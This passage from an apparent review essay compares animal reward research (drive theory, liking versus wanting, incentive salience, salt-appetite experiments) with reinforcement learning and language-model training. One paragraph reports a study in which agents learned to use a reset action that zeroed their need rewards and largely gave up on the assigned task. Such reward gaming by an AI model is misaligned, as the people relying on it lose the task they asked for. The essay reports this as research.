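In the third row, the rats behaved as if they had learned nothing from the cue. In the model, this happens because a small m makes every error small, so V hardly changes during training. The usual error, which has no need term, predicts the same pattern in all four groups, but the rats showed three patterns. However, the researchers chose the two values of m themselves, and Cone's groups were small.

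Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, tested the full theory, including the estimate from taste. Rats that are short of sodium like lithium chloride as much as table salt, apparently because the two taste alike, but show little interest in potassium chloride. The researchers adjusted the model until potassium chloride made up about a tenth of what its simulated rats drank, as in real rats. They compared the model's prediction errors with dopamine recordings. In both, sodium and lithium produced a response but potassium did not, and the response to sodium was larger in the first five infusions than in the last five.

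This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers had given sodium and lithium the same initial estimate, so the model had to treat them alike at first. An ordinary prediction error could also shrink over ten infusions as the rats came to expect them. The model did not differ significantly from the recordings, but each comparison included only five or six rats.

The model makes the risky prediction that rats short of sodium will stop drinking lithium chloride once they learn that it doesn't relieve the shortage. Lithium chloride also causes nausea, as in Adams and Dickinson's experiment with sucrose pellets, so an experimenter would have to rule out nausea as the reason the rats stopped.

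*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites stronger biological evidence from Grove and colleagues, who found a pathway that carries information about the body's fluid balance to dopamine neurons. Grove's group separated the effects of fluid in the mouth from its effects after absorption, and found that mice can learn to prefer a fluid because it rehydrates them. A brain would need a later signal like this to correct the estimates it makes from taste.

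### Agents built with needs

Researchers have also built artificial agents whose rewards depend on an internal state. Shuvaev and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, placed an agent in a grid of four rooms, one each for water, food, sleep and play. Its motivation for each resource grew by one at every step, up to a limit. When it entered a room, it received a reward equal to its current motivation for that room's resource, and that motivation then fell to zero. An agent that stayed in one room averaged a reward of 0.5 per step, and one that moved back and forth between two rooms averaged 1. With a high enough limit, an agent that toured all four rooms averaged 3.3.

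Networks that received the four motivation levels as an input learned the best strategy at both high and low limits. Shuvaev and colleagues then trained 41 networks with the same rewards but replaced that input with zeros. Only one learned the tour, and 13 did worse than an agent moving at random. The same room can give nine points at one moment and nothing at the next, and a network without the motivation input has trouble predicting which. The researchers also trained a single network with limits from 1 to 10. It switched strategies as soon as the limit changed, without any change to its weights. At a limit of 15, which was outside its training range, it found a new route that earned slightly more than the ordinary tour.

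The researchers compared a similar network with recordings from 149 neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region of the brain's reward system, in three mice. Tones signaled water, a puff of air or nothing. Water and air puffs came in separate blocks of trials, and the tone for "nothing" was the same in both. At baseline, 55 neurons were more active in the water blocks and 19 in the air-puff blocks. The network also developed two opposed groups of units whose baseline activity shifted between blocks. When the researchers removed the network's motivation input, the two groups still formed, but their baseline activity no longer shifted.

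That input was a label, +1 in water blocks and −1 in air-puff blocks. The comparison suggests that these neurons carry information about which kind of block the mouse is in. It doesn't show that they track a bodily need, because the experiment did not vary how thirsty the mice were.

Other projects give agents needs closer to those in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulated animals that learned whole-body movement because they had to reach food to regulate their internal state. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents receive reward for reducing their own drive, and some can also sense a partner's internal state. A 2026 workshop paper, *Testing Behavioral Theories of Motivation in Atari Agents*, proposes adding mechanisms from several theories of motivation to the same model-free learner and comparing how the agents explore and respond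 to cues. Its experiments are still in progress, so it doesn't yet provide evidence for any of the theories.

A reward based on need has a ceiling, because an agent can't relieve more need than it has. Some researchers have hoped this would make such rewards safer to optimise. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested the idea with agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal and for relieving three growing needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open things. They learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs when they had no way to cheat, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero.

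The agents could have earned more reward by reaching the goal than by giving up on it. A run that failed to reach the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total, while the best routes to the goal earned at least 1.46 in the layouts Metoyer checked. The learning algorithm failed to find those routes, perhaps because pressing the reset almost at random already earned most of the 0.75. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 per reset raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 20 out of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3.

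The results come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm, but they show that a limit on reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will do its task. Metoyer also found that agents learned about as fast when their needs did not grow back, so the extra reward seems to have helped because it pointed them towards keys and doors, not because the needs returned.

### What a drive would be in AI training

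To have a drive in Keramati and Gutkin's sense, an AI system would need an internal quantity with a preferred level, something that moves the quantity away from that level, and a reward that depends on the gap. A grader's score for a language model has none of these features. For example, a program that checks algebra scores the answer regardless of the model's internal state, so it gives the same 1 for the ten-thousandth correct answer as for the first.

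Under DeepSeek's algorithm, reward can keep changing the model however much it has already received. A question stops changing the model once all 16 attempts are right, which resembles satiation, but this happens only because the model has nothing left to learn from that question. The same reward changes the model again if it gets a harder question right in some attempts and wrong in others.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats homeostasis as a mathematical problem. An ordinary agent maximises its expected total reward, so one more point is always worth having. A homeostatic agent instead tries to bring a total to a particular level, so it must keep a record of its current total, called its stock. If the target is 10 and the stock is 9, one more point brings the agent to its target, but five more would leave it further away than before.

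Engineers sometimes set targets for language models that are good enough rather than as high as possible. The method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) picks outputs that score as high as possible on one main criterion and meet an acceptable threshold on the others. These thresholds resemble set points, but the method applies them when the model is in use, not during training. No internal supply runs down between answers, so the model has no growing need to meet.

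The estimate from taste has a closer counterpart in the reward model, which scores an answer from its text, much as taste predicts what food will do for the body. A wrong answer that sounds right can earn a high score, just as saccharin tastes sweet without providing energy. An animal's body can later detect what the food did, but a reward model stays the same unless engineers collect new judgments and retrain it. The comparison is also limited because the reward model estimates how good an answer is for someone else, not how well it would meet one of the language model's own needs.

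The drive model therefore fits current language models less well than it fits agents that engineers could build. A language model might still develop an internal state that works like a need, since the training algorithm doesn't dictate what the network represents. But Shuvaev and colleagues got networks to act on changing needs by making the rewards depend on those needs and giving the networks direct information about them. A language model's score doesn't depend on any such state, so ordinary training does little to encourage one.

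## Reward as pleasure, and the evidence that liking and wanting come apart

The obvious explanation for why a rat works for saccharin is that saccharin tastes good. On the hedonic view of reward, animals repeat what has given them pleasure and pursue what they expect to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple picture that often underlies this view, in which pleasure is a uniform feature of conscious experience that is plainly good in itself and therefore attracts whoever feels it.

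The hedonic view fits well with the results that Hull's theory couldn't explain. Saccharin is pleasant even though it meets no need, and a rat can't taste milk pumped into its stomach, even though the milk does meet a need. The view also offers an answer to the reward paradox, because an animal that feels pleasure has an internal way to score what happens to it.

Pleasure could also explain how animals compare very different things. Philosophers and psychologists call the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling its *valence*. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, describes how people often choose by imagining each option, noticing how good or bad each one feels, and taking the one that feels best. If the outcome is more pleasant than expected, the brain raises its stored value for outcomes of that kind. This is the prediction-error rule from reinforcement learning, with pleasure in place of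 reward.

On the hedonic view, pleasure both teaches an animal what to do and is what the animal seeks. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Dopamine as the carrier of pleasure

In the late 1970s the psychologist Roy Wise proposed a mechanism for the hedonic view. In *Major attenuation of food reward with performance-sparing doses of pimozide*, Wise, Spindler and Legault (1978) trained 48 rats to press a lever for food or saccharin. They then tested the rats with the usual reward, with no reward, or with the reward after a dose of pimozide, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The drugged rats behaved like the unrewarded ones. Both groups started each session pressing vigorously and then slowed down. If pimozide had only made pressing difficult, the drugged rats should have been slow from the start.

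Wise concluded that dopamine turns sensations into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria or 'yumminess'". Berridge and Robinson (1998) quote this line in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, a review that argues against it. They acknowledge that evidence from drugs supported the hypothesis well, since most addictive drugs increase dopamine activity and many produce euphoria. Wise later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure, but a 2023 review, *From Reward to Anhedonia*, still gives dopamine a critical role in the subjective pleasure of natural rewards.

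Lever-pressing experiments measure only how hard an animal will work. Experimenters inferred enjoyment from that effort by assuming that animals want things exactly as much as they like them. A drug that reduced only wanting would produce the same results.

Salamone and colleagues found signs that food keeps its appeal when dopamine is low. They gave rats a choice between a maze arm with several food pellets behind a 44-centimetre barrier and an open arm with half as many. Normal rats climbed the barrier, while rats with impaired dopamine took the smaller, easier meal. But when the open arm was empty, the impaired rats climbed the barrier, which they probably would not have done if the food had lost all its value.

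The timing of dopamine activity also counts against Wise's hypothesis. If the hypothesis were right, dopamine neurons should be most active while an animal is enjoying its reward, but they often respond more to a cue for food than to the food, as they did in Schultz's monkeys. In rats that had learned to press for heroin, Kiyatkin and Rebec recorded neurons whose activity grew over roughly the last 40 seconds before a press and fell after the drug arrived. Berridge and Robinson don't treat this evidence as decisive, because a cue might itself be pleasurable and because dopamine rose only when the food or heroin came in some other studies.

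Cocaine and amphetamine affect several chemical systems in the brain, so dopamine need not be the source of the euphoria they cause. Some medicines block dopamine reuptake more strongly than cocaine does, yet many of them produce no comparable high, and one, mazindol, reportedly makes people feel worse.

### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

To separate the two possibilities, experimenters needed a measure of enjoyment that didn't depend on an animal's willingness to work, and they found one in facial reactions to taste. Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they could have learned to make expressions for other people. Apes and monkeys react similarly, and rats show related reactions. A rat rhythmically sticks out its tongue and licks its paws when it tastes sugar, but gapes and shakes its head when it tastes bitter quinine.

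The experimenter runs a solution into the rat's mouth through a fine tube and later counts the reactions in slow-motion video. The rat doesn't have to approach the food, choose it or swallow it willingly, so the test works even on an animal that has stopped seeking food.

Berridge and Robinson use "liking", in quotation marks, for what this test measures, a basic evaluation that usually produces conscious pleasure but can occur without it. They use "wanting" for the process that makes a reward attractive and moves an animal to pursue it. This process can also be unconscious.

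Berridge later cited evidence that people can have unconscious reactions of this sort. In one experiment, thirsty people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink than after neutral ones, and were willing to pay more for it. After angry faces, they drank less and were willing to pay less. Their ratings of their mood did not change.

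### Rats without dopamine

Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine will starve with food in front of them, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. Wise hypothesized that food no longer gives these rats pleasure. Berridge and Robinson tested this by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Twelve of them ate nothing by choice throughout the first series of tests, which ended 17 days after surgery, and the researchers kept them alive with liquid food by tube.

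These rats reacted to sugar as positively as healthy rats did, and more positively to a strong solution than to a weak one. They also reacted normally to quinine. Rats in an earlier study had lost only 85% of their dopamine on average, so the little that survived might have been enough. In this study, eight of the twelve rats had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum, a large region deep in the brain. They averaged 5.9 positive reactions to sugar, against 3.3 for the healthy rats. Three had also lost more than 99% in the nucleus accumbens, a nearby region that is central to reward, and they too showed no loss of positive reactions.

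Berridge and Robinson tested whether these reactions were only reflexes. A rat still reacts to sweet and bitter tastes after surgeons have disconnected its brainstem from the rest of its brain, so the dopamine-depleted rats might have reacted normally even if they no longer enjoyed anything. But a rat with a disconnected brainstem can't learn to dislike a taste that has made it ill. Berridge and Robinson gave eight dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet mixture, followed each time by a nauseating injection of lithium chloride. After three pairings the rats gaped at the mixture, just as healthy rats did, which showed that their reactions still reflected an evaluation that requires the forebrain.

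The researchers also tried to increase "liking" with diazepam, a sedative that makes normal rats react more positively to sweetness. It had the same effect in the depleted rats. In the three with the greatest losses, the average rose from about 5 positive reactions to about 14, though the difference was not statistically significant with so few animals.

The samples were all small, and finding no difference between groups doesn't prove that they were equal. The rats learned a new dislike, but that doesn't show they could have learned a new "like". Even so, Wise's hypothesis predicts a large loss of pleasure in animals that starve rather than eat, and there was no sign of one.

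Linda Parker's laboratory had seemed to find such a loss with pimozide, reporting that the drug reduced positive reactions to sugar and increased negative reactions to quinine when the solution ran for several minutes. The two sides then worked together on *Pimozide does not shift palatability* (1997) and found that the drug usually left the first reactions to a taste unchanged. Positive and negative reactions then faded together, as they would if the rats found it harder to keep moving. Disgust had appeared to increase because the drugged rats moved around less, so the camera caught more of their gapes.

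### More eating without more "liking"

The reverse case would be an animal that wants food more without liking it more. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein looked for one using electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, the same method that had produced evidence against drive theory. They tested whether the current made rats eat by making food taste better. With the current on, the rats ate avidly but did not react more positively to tastes. If anything, they showed more signs of disgust.

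Not everything that changes appetite has such a lopsided effect. Berridge and Robinson's review allows a comparison:

| Condition | Eating | Reactions to sweet tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hunger | Rises | More positive |
| Morphine | Rises | More positive |
| Damage to the ventral pallidum | Stops | Disgust |
| Current in the lateral hypothalamus | Rises | No more positive, perhaps more disgust |
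| Destruction of dopamine neurons | Stops | Normal |

The last two rows are hard to explain if facial reactions are just another measure of appetite. The first three rows show that the test can detect changes in "liking", so its failure to detect one after dopamine loss is evidence that "liking" did not change.

Morphine acts on the brain's opioid receptors, so its effect suggests that "liking" depends partly on them. In a chapter of *The Psychology of Desire* (2015), Morten Kringelbach and Berridge describe "hedonic hotspots" in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, where injecting an opioid drug can double or triple the number of positive reactions to sweetness. In rats, each hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in size. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Berridge mapped the hotspot in the accumbens by injecting such a drug at many points. Injections across a wide area of the accumbens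 made rats eat more, but only those that reached the hotspot also increased their "liking" reactions.

### What people report

People can say how much they want or like something, which should make the two easier to tell apart. Brauer and de Wit gave volunteers amphetamine with pimozide, a dopamine blocker. Pimozide did not change how much the volunteers said they liked the drug, but the highest dose reduced how much they said they wanted it. Across ten studies that combined amphetamine with a dopamine blocker, the blocker reduced euphoria in only two, typically at doses that were themselves unpleasant. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rated sweet and salty tastes at least as pleasant as healthy people did.

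Haney and colleagues tested the opposite change by giving people addicted to cocaine a drug that stimulates dopamine receptors. The participants said they wanted cocaine, alcohol and nicotine more than usual, but when they took cocaine, they liked it less and felt less high.

Some results do not fit the view that dopamine affects wanting but not liking. Berger and colleagues showed people with a cocaine addiction a video of someone preparing crack. A dopamine blocker reduced their craving, as Berridge and Robinson would expect, but it also reduced the slight high that some got from watching, though by less. In a more serious exception, Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave people drugs before they listened to music in a 2019 study. A drug that raises dopamine increased both their pleasure and their willingness to pay for the music, and one that blocks dopamine receptors reduced both. The pleasure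 of music may depend heavily on anticipation, which would give dopamine a larger role than it has in the pleasure of tasting sugar. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result for sweetness may not hold for every pleasure.

Ratings are also an imperfect measure of "liking" and "wanting" in the technical sense, because someone whose surroundings suddenly seemed more attractive might well describe the change as pleasure. In 2020 Sebastian Korb and colleagues partly avoided this problem by recording the activity of people's facial muscles. A drug that blocked dopamine receptors and one that blocked opioid receptors both made people work less hard for food, but only the opioid blocker weakened positive facial reactions when people received rewards they liked. Neither drug changed what people said about their wanting or liking. The human evidence therefore supports the distinction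 between wanting and liking, but less clearly than the experiments on rats do.

### Rolls: one reward, two states

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls sees less need for separate processes of liking and wanting. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he proposes that genes specify perhaps a hundred basic rewards and punishers, such as sweetness, pain and a pleasant touch. In his account, an animal is in a motivational state while it acts to get a reward, and in an emotional state when it gets the reward or fails to get it. Once genes have made sweetness rewarding, they don't have to specify separately that an animal should seek sweet food and enjoy it.

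If Rolls is right, "wanting" and "liking" normally go together because they are responses to the same reward at different times. The split would then appear mainly when experimenters interfere with the system with toxins, drugs or electrodes, and the clearest evidence for it does come from such interference.

Berridge and Robinson accept part of this. They say that "liking" and learning ordinarily coordinate "wanting", and that the circuits for "liking" and "wanting" lie close together and may be directly connected. But interfering with a system is a normal way to find out whether parts that usually work together can work separately. Rolls's theory explains why "liking" and "wanting" usually agree, and doesn't rule out separate mechanisms downstream of a shared reward.

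Rolls also concedes that habits involve little or no emotion, so an animal may keep working out of habit for something it would no longer enjoy. But habit can't easily explain the electrode results, because a rat that eats when the current comes on is not repeating a well-practised response to it. Researchers still disagree about how often "wanting" and "liking" separate in animals and people that no one has interfered with.

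### Carruthers: what kind of wanting?

*Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft by Carruthers, gives an everyday example of wanting without liking. Carruthers sometimes plays solitaire as a break from writing, decides that the current game will be the last, and then starts another. By then the game is boring, Carruthers expects no pleasure from winning, and the thought of returning to work isn't unpleasant. This is only one person's introspection, but the example involves no electrode or drug.

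Carruthers accepts that the brain has separate networks for "liking" and "wanting", but disputes how those terms are applied to ordinary desire. Someone who longs for a cold drink sees it as good and already finds the thought of it pleasant, so Carruthers classes felt desire with "liking". In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of a 2025 book, Carruthers goes further and defines a desire as a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. Desires also include an automatic urge to act, but people mainly weigh the pleasure when deciding what to do.

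In Carruthers's view, the "wanting" that can occur without "liking" is a goal or an intention. People can adopt a goal after imagining the result and finding it attractive, but a cue can also trigger a goal directly because of past rewards. As evidence for the direct route, Carruthers's draft cites an experiment with rats that had learned to pull a chain for food. When a drug made them feel sick, they kept pulling the chain until they had tasted the food in that state. Carruthers argues that if the rats had been choosing by imagining the food, the thought of it should have put them off at once.

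This reading fits people who plan carefully to get something they expect not to enjoy. It fits less well with the way "wanting" makes particular sights and objects attractive, since someone can intend to file a tax return without finding the form attractive. Carruthers admits he cannot explain why an addict's goal is so much more pressing than the goal of winning at solitaire. The disagreement matters when looking for these states in a machine, because a system could have goals in Carruthers's sense without having anything like pleasure or anything that makes cues attractive.

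### What could play the part of "liking" in a trained network

In animals, "liking" is an internal response to a reward that has just arrived. It varies with how good the reward is, changes with learning and hunger, and can persist after the animal has stopped pursuing anything. Carruthers adds that valence helps an animal choose, corrects its stored values and draws its attention. A counterpart in a trained network would need at least some of these features.

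In the ordinary training of language models, the reward number is a poor candidate for pleasure, though it is the obvious one. Only the training algorithm receives the number, so the number can't affect what the model notices or chooses while answering. After training, the model goes on answering questions, usually with no reward at all.

Whether rewards are positive or negative also makes no difference to what the model learns. In the earlier example of DeepSeek's algorithm, 4 of 16 answers were right, and right answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0. Suppose instead that right answers earn 0 and wrong ones −1. The average drops from 0.25 to −0.75, but every answer is as far from the average as before, so the algorithm changes the model in the same way. Two models trained in these two ways, from the same start and with the same random choices, would end up identical, even though one received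 only rewards of 0 and 1 and the other only 0 and −1. So even if positive rewards were pleasures and negative ones pains, that difference would have no effect on the trained models.

During training, one could reasonably count the training algorithm as part of the agent, along with the network, and say that the agent receives the reward. But the response to the reward would then belong to a combination of programs that no longer exists when people use the model. In designs that feed the reward to the network as an input, the network's reaction to that input would be the better candidate for "liking".

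In 2015 Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike proposed defining a reinforcement learning agent's happiness as its prediction error. By their definition an agent is happy when things go better than it expected, and good fortune that it can fully predict stops making it happy. Human moods work somewhat like this. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues found that people's happiness during a gambling game depended on their recent expectations and prediction errors, not on how much they had won overall.

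The view that pleasure is prediction error is a less convincing account of the pleasure of a taste. A meal can be as good as expected and still be delicious. In Carruthers's account, the brain gets the error by comparing the pleasure it receives with the pleasure it expected, so the pleasure and the error are different quantities. Also, if dopamine carries the prediction error and the error is pleasure, rats without dopamine should not have "liked" sugar, but they did. And in policy-gradient training, the quantity closest to a prediction error, the reward minus the baseline, belongs to the training algorithm just as the reward does.

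In some systems, the component that predicts reward shares weights with the policy, so a learned estimate of value is part of the network itself. This estimate is a candidate for pleasure that fits Carruthers's theory, in which pleasure and displeasure represent how good or bad things are for an animal. But a value estimate predicts future reward, so it is closer to anticipation than to enjoyment. Grinding coffee beans, for example, has value because it leads to coffee, even though the grinding is no fun. DeepSeek's algorithm also has no separate value network, although a language model might learn on its own to estimate how well an answer is going.

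That leaves a representation of success. Carruthers notes that people feel pleasure when they reach a goal or progress towards it, and displeasure when something blocks them. A coding model may have an internal state that represents its program as working. This state would arise inside the network when the model reads its test results, and could affect what the model does next. It could also differ from the reward, since a model can be wrong about having succeeded.

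However, a model can represent success without valuing it. For example, it can represent that a character in a story has won a race without the win affecting its own choices. To make the comparison with "liking" convincing, researchers would have to find a state that follows success on many kinds of task and show that it changes how the model evaluates what it has done. They could then try to alter that state without changing how hard the model works towards its goals, as Berridge and Robinson did with rats.

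Whether a state in the network matches pleasure also depends on what pleasure is. Some philosophers hold that pleasure is a kind of command, "more of this!", rather than a representation of value. They would look for a state that makes the network act to prolong it, not one that only records success.

A model's statements about its feelings would not establish whether it feels pleasure. Berridge pointed out in 2018 that a program might soon talk convincingly about enjoying a sunset without having any feelings, and that people often misdescribe their own emotions. An internal state that worked like "liking" would not show that the model felt anything either, because researchers defined "liking" so that they could study it in rats without first deciding what a rat feels.

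## Incentive salience: how rewards and their cues become wanted

Berridge and Robinson think that dopamine produces not pleasure but "wanting", which they also call *incentive salience*. A sound or an object with incentive salience catches an animal's attention, draws it closer and spurs it to work for the reward.

In ordinary wanting, a person has a goal and a belief about how to reach it. Someone saving for a pension can keep both for decades without feeling drawn to anything. "Wanting", by contrast, usually comes in short bursts, when a cue is present or when a person vividly imagines the reward. Berridge illustrates this with Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited a few minutes. The children found it much harder to wait when they could see a marshmallow. Those who succeeded often looked away or imagined the taste of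 pretzels.

### A cue, a state and a pull

The theory builds on the work of the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s Bindra proposed that a cue that predicts a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s Toates added that this power depends on the state of the animal's body, just as the pleasure of food depends on hunger.

Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. When the light comes on, the rat's brain combines what it learned with how hungry the rat is now. This determines how attractive the light and the food become at that moment. When the light goes off, the attraction fades, even though the rat is still hungry.

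In this account, hunger makes food and its cues more attractive rather than directly pushing an animal to act. This explains why rats eat more when they meet a cue for food but not when they return to a place where they were often hungry. Without a cue, a state like hunger may have very little effect on behavior. According to Berridge, people who run short of salt for the first time sometimes report feeling slightly ill without craving salt, but they can come to want it intensely once they encounter salt or something they associate with it.

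The theory also allows the brain state to arise first and become attached to a target afterwards. When doctors in Germany first switched on an electrode in one man's nucleus accumbens, he said that he was in Cologne, had never visited its cathedral and planned to go. He went the day after the operation. This is only an anecdote, and he might have gone anyway.

### Is "wanting" only a learned value?

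A simpler theory leaves out the bodily state. In *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003), McClure, Daw and Montague proposed that incentive salience is just the future reward an animal has learned to expect. In their model, dopamine carries the prediction error, δ, which corrects the animal's stored values and also raises the chance that the animal will take an action that seems likely to turn out better than expected.

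They applied the model to an experiment by Ikemoto and Panksepp, who trained rats to run along a maze to a bottle of sugar solution. When the experimenters interfered with dopamine, the rats ran much more slowly, but they drank normal amounts if someone put them next to the bottle. In the model, the animal considers a step, works out the prediction error that the step would bring, and takes it with probability

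P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(δ − b))).

Here m is a constant and b is the strength of the dopamine-blocking drug. If m is 2 and δ is 1, the chance of taking the step is 88% without the drug and 50% when b is 1. A drugged rat therefore hesitates more at every point in the maze, even though it has not forgotten anything.

The model also explains why small doses take effect gradually. Wise and colleagues found that rats on a low dose of pimozide at first ran for food as fast as usual, then slowed down over repeated runs. McClure and colleagues subtract b from the error when the animal learns as well as when it chooses, so a drugged animal that gets exactly the food it expected learns as if it had got less, and its stored values fall a little each time. Berridge and Robinson had only an informal explanation for this decline.

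In this model, however, a cue's stored value changes only through experience. If an animal's bodily state suddenly changes, the cue should keep its old value until the animal encounters the reward again.

### Adding the state of the body

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, added a factor for the animal's current state, written κ (kappa). The incentive salience of a cue is

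Ṽ = r̃(r, κ) + γV(s′).

In this equation r is the reward that the animal has learned to associate with the cue, V(s′) is the learned value of what comes next, and γ is the usual discount. The function r̃ adjusts the learned reward to the animal's state, and it takes one of two forms:

r̃ = κr or r̃ = r + log κ.

κ is always positive. It equals 1 when the animal is in the same state as during learning, and the equation then gives the ordinary learned value. An appetite or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt makes salt cues more attractive without doing the same for sugar cues. The stored values of r and V do not change.

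Zhang and colleagues use multiplication when a cue becomes more or less attractive, and addition when it changes from bad to good or the reverse. In one of their simulations, an animal learns from an unpleasant taste that a cue is worth −1.3. Ignoring what comes next, the two rules give:

| κ | κ × (−1.3) | −1.3 + log κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −3.60 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
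| 4 | −5.20 | +0.09 |
| 5 | −6.50 | +0.31 |

The first rule multiplies the salt cue's negative value by a positive number, so a strong appetite for salt would make the cue even more repulsive. Under the second rule, the cue becomes attractive once log κ exceeds 1.3, or κ exceeds about 3.7.

A negative κ would also change the sign, but it would reverse the animal's preferences. Suppose weak, medium and strong salt solutions are worth −0.2, −0.7 and −1.3. Multiplying by −1 would make the strongest solution the best. Adding 2 to each gives 1.8, 1.3 and 0.7, so the weakest is still the best. Zhang and colleagues think adding is closer to what happens when a change in the body makes a whole family of tastes better or worse.

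Having two rules is a weakness. A researcher has to know whether a cue's value will change sign before choosing which rule to apply, so the model can't predict the change in advance. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, showed that multiplication is enough if a taste has several features and each has its own κ. In their example, a salty drink is good because it supplies salt and bad because too much salt is dangerous. The moderate solution scores 0.5 for supply and 0 for danger, and the strong one scores 1 and −1. With the weight on danger fixed at 2, the totals depend on the animal's need for salt:

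| Need for salt | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

As the need rises from 1 to 3, the strong solution changes from bad to good, but the moderate one remains better. This explanation is simpler than switching rules, but it accounts for a preference for the moderate solution only up to a certain level of need. With these numbers, an animal whose need is above 4 should prefer the strong solution, which an experiment could check.

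### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Testing whether a bodily state can change a cue's value without new learning requires a state that the animal has never been in. Sodium shortage is suitable because laboratory food contains plenty of sodium. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, worked with 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A lever came out of one wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever in the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar solution. A third lever predicted nothing.

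The rats did not have to press anything to get either solution. After at least 50 pairings they approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt by the next day, and presented the levers again without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more inclined to chew metal.

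New learning can't explain this change. The rats had found the solution disgusting whenever they tasted it, and they had not yet tasted it in their new state, so a stored value built from those experiences would have been negative. When the researchers later gave the salt solution after the lever, the rats showed signs of enjoying it but were no more attracted to the lever than before. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the lever brought back a memory of the sensation of saltiness, and that the rats' brains gave that sensation a new value in response to the shortage.

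Several days later, when the rats had recovered, the lever became partly repulsive again. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because in the meantime the rats had been free to drink a milder salt solution and could have learned from it.

The experiment also doesn't separate "wanting" from "liking". In more than 80% of the rats, the lever came to trigger the facial reactions that go with pleasant tastes, so the rats may have approached it partly because it made them expect something nice. The experiment doesn't rule out every rival theory of learning either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model-based system could produce the same result if it could work out how an outcome would taste in a state the animal had never experienced. They think such a system fits less well with how quickly "wanting" disappears when the cue does, since an animal that had worked out that salt was now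 valuable should keep pursuing it.

### Does salt appetite need dopamine?

In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. Fos rose sharply when rats short of sodium saw the salt lever, especially in the nucleus accumbens but also in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. The shortage alone had a smaller effect. These measurements show which regions became active, but not whether dopamine caused the attraction.

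Other experiments make dopamine's role less certain. Cone's rats learned a cue for salt while in a normal state. When they later ran short of sodium, their dopamine responded to the salt but not to the cue. If dopamine makes a cue attractive as soon as the body changes, it should have responded to the cue as well.

Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, found that dopamine neurons in six rats became less active when the rats tasted a strong salt solution in a normal state, but much more active when they were short of sodium. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce how much of the solution rats drank, while shutting down the nucleus accumbens did. After the shutdown, rats drank less often but for about as long each time, as if they were less motivated to drink the solution but liked it as much as before.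 Even then, rats short of sodium drank a substantial amount.

Verharen and colleagues conclude that dopamine neurons register the change in the value of salt, but that the change begins elsewhere in the brain. They tested the blocking drug's effect on drinking, not on approach to a cue, so dopamine might still be necessary for the lever's attraction, though no one has shown that it is.

### When an animal has to taste the reward first

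Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found what looks like the opposite. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Sugar water is much better than dry pellets for a thirsty rat, yet the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had already been given sugar water and pellets while thirsty, without a lever or chain. In the same test, these rats strongly preferred the lever.

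So the rats had to learn from experience how good sugar water was when they were thirsty, which is another case of incentive learning. Incentive learning also helps explain Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats stopped pressing a lever for pellets that had made them ill. Those rats had encountered the pellets again after the first injection, so they'd had a chance to find out that they no longer liked them.

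The difference might lie in whether the animal is responding to a cue or choosing an action. In the Dead Sea experiment, the lever was a signal the rats could not control, while Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to act to get a drink. Robinson and Berridge favour an explanation of this kind. They note that rats newly short of salt have also failed to work for it when they had to rely on remembering what an action had brought them. But in other experiments, a shortage of sodium immediately made rats press a lever they associated with salt.

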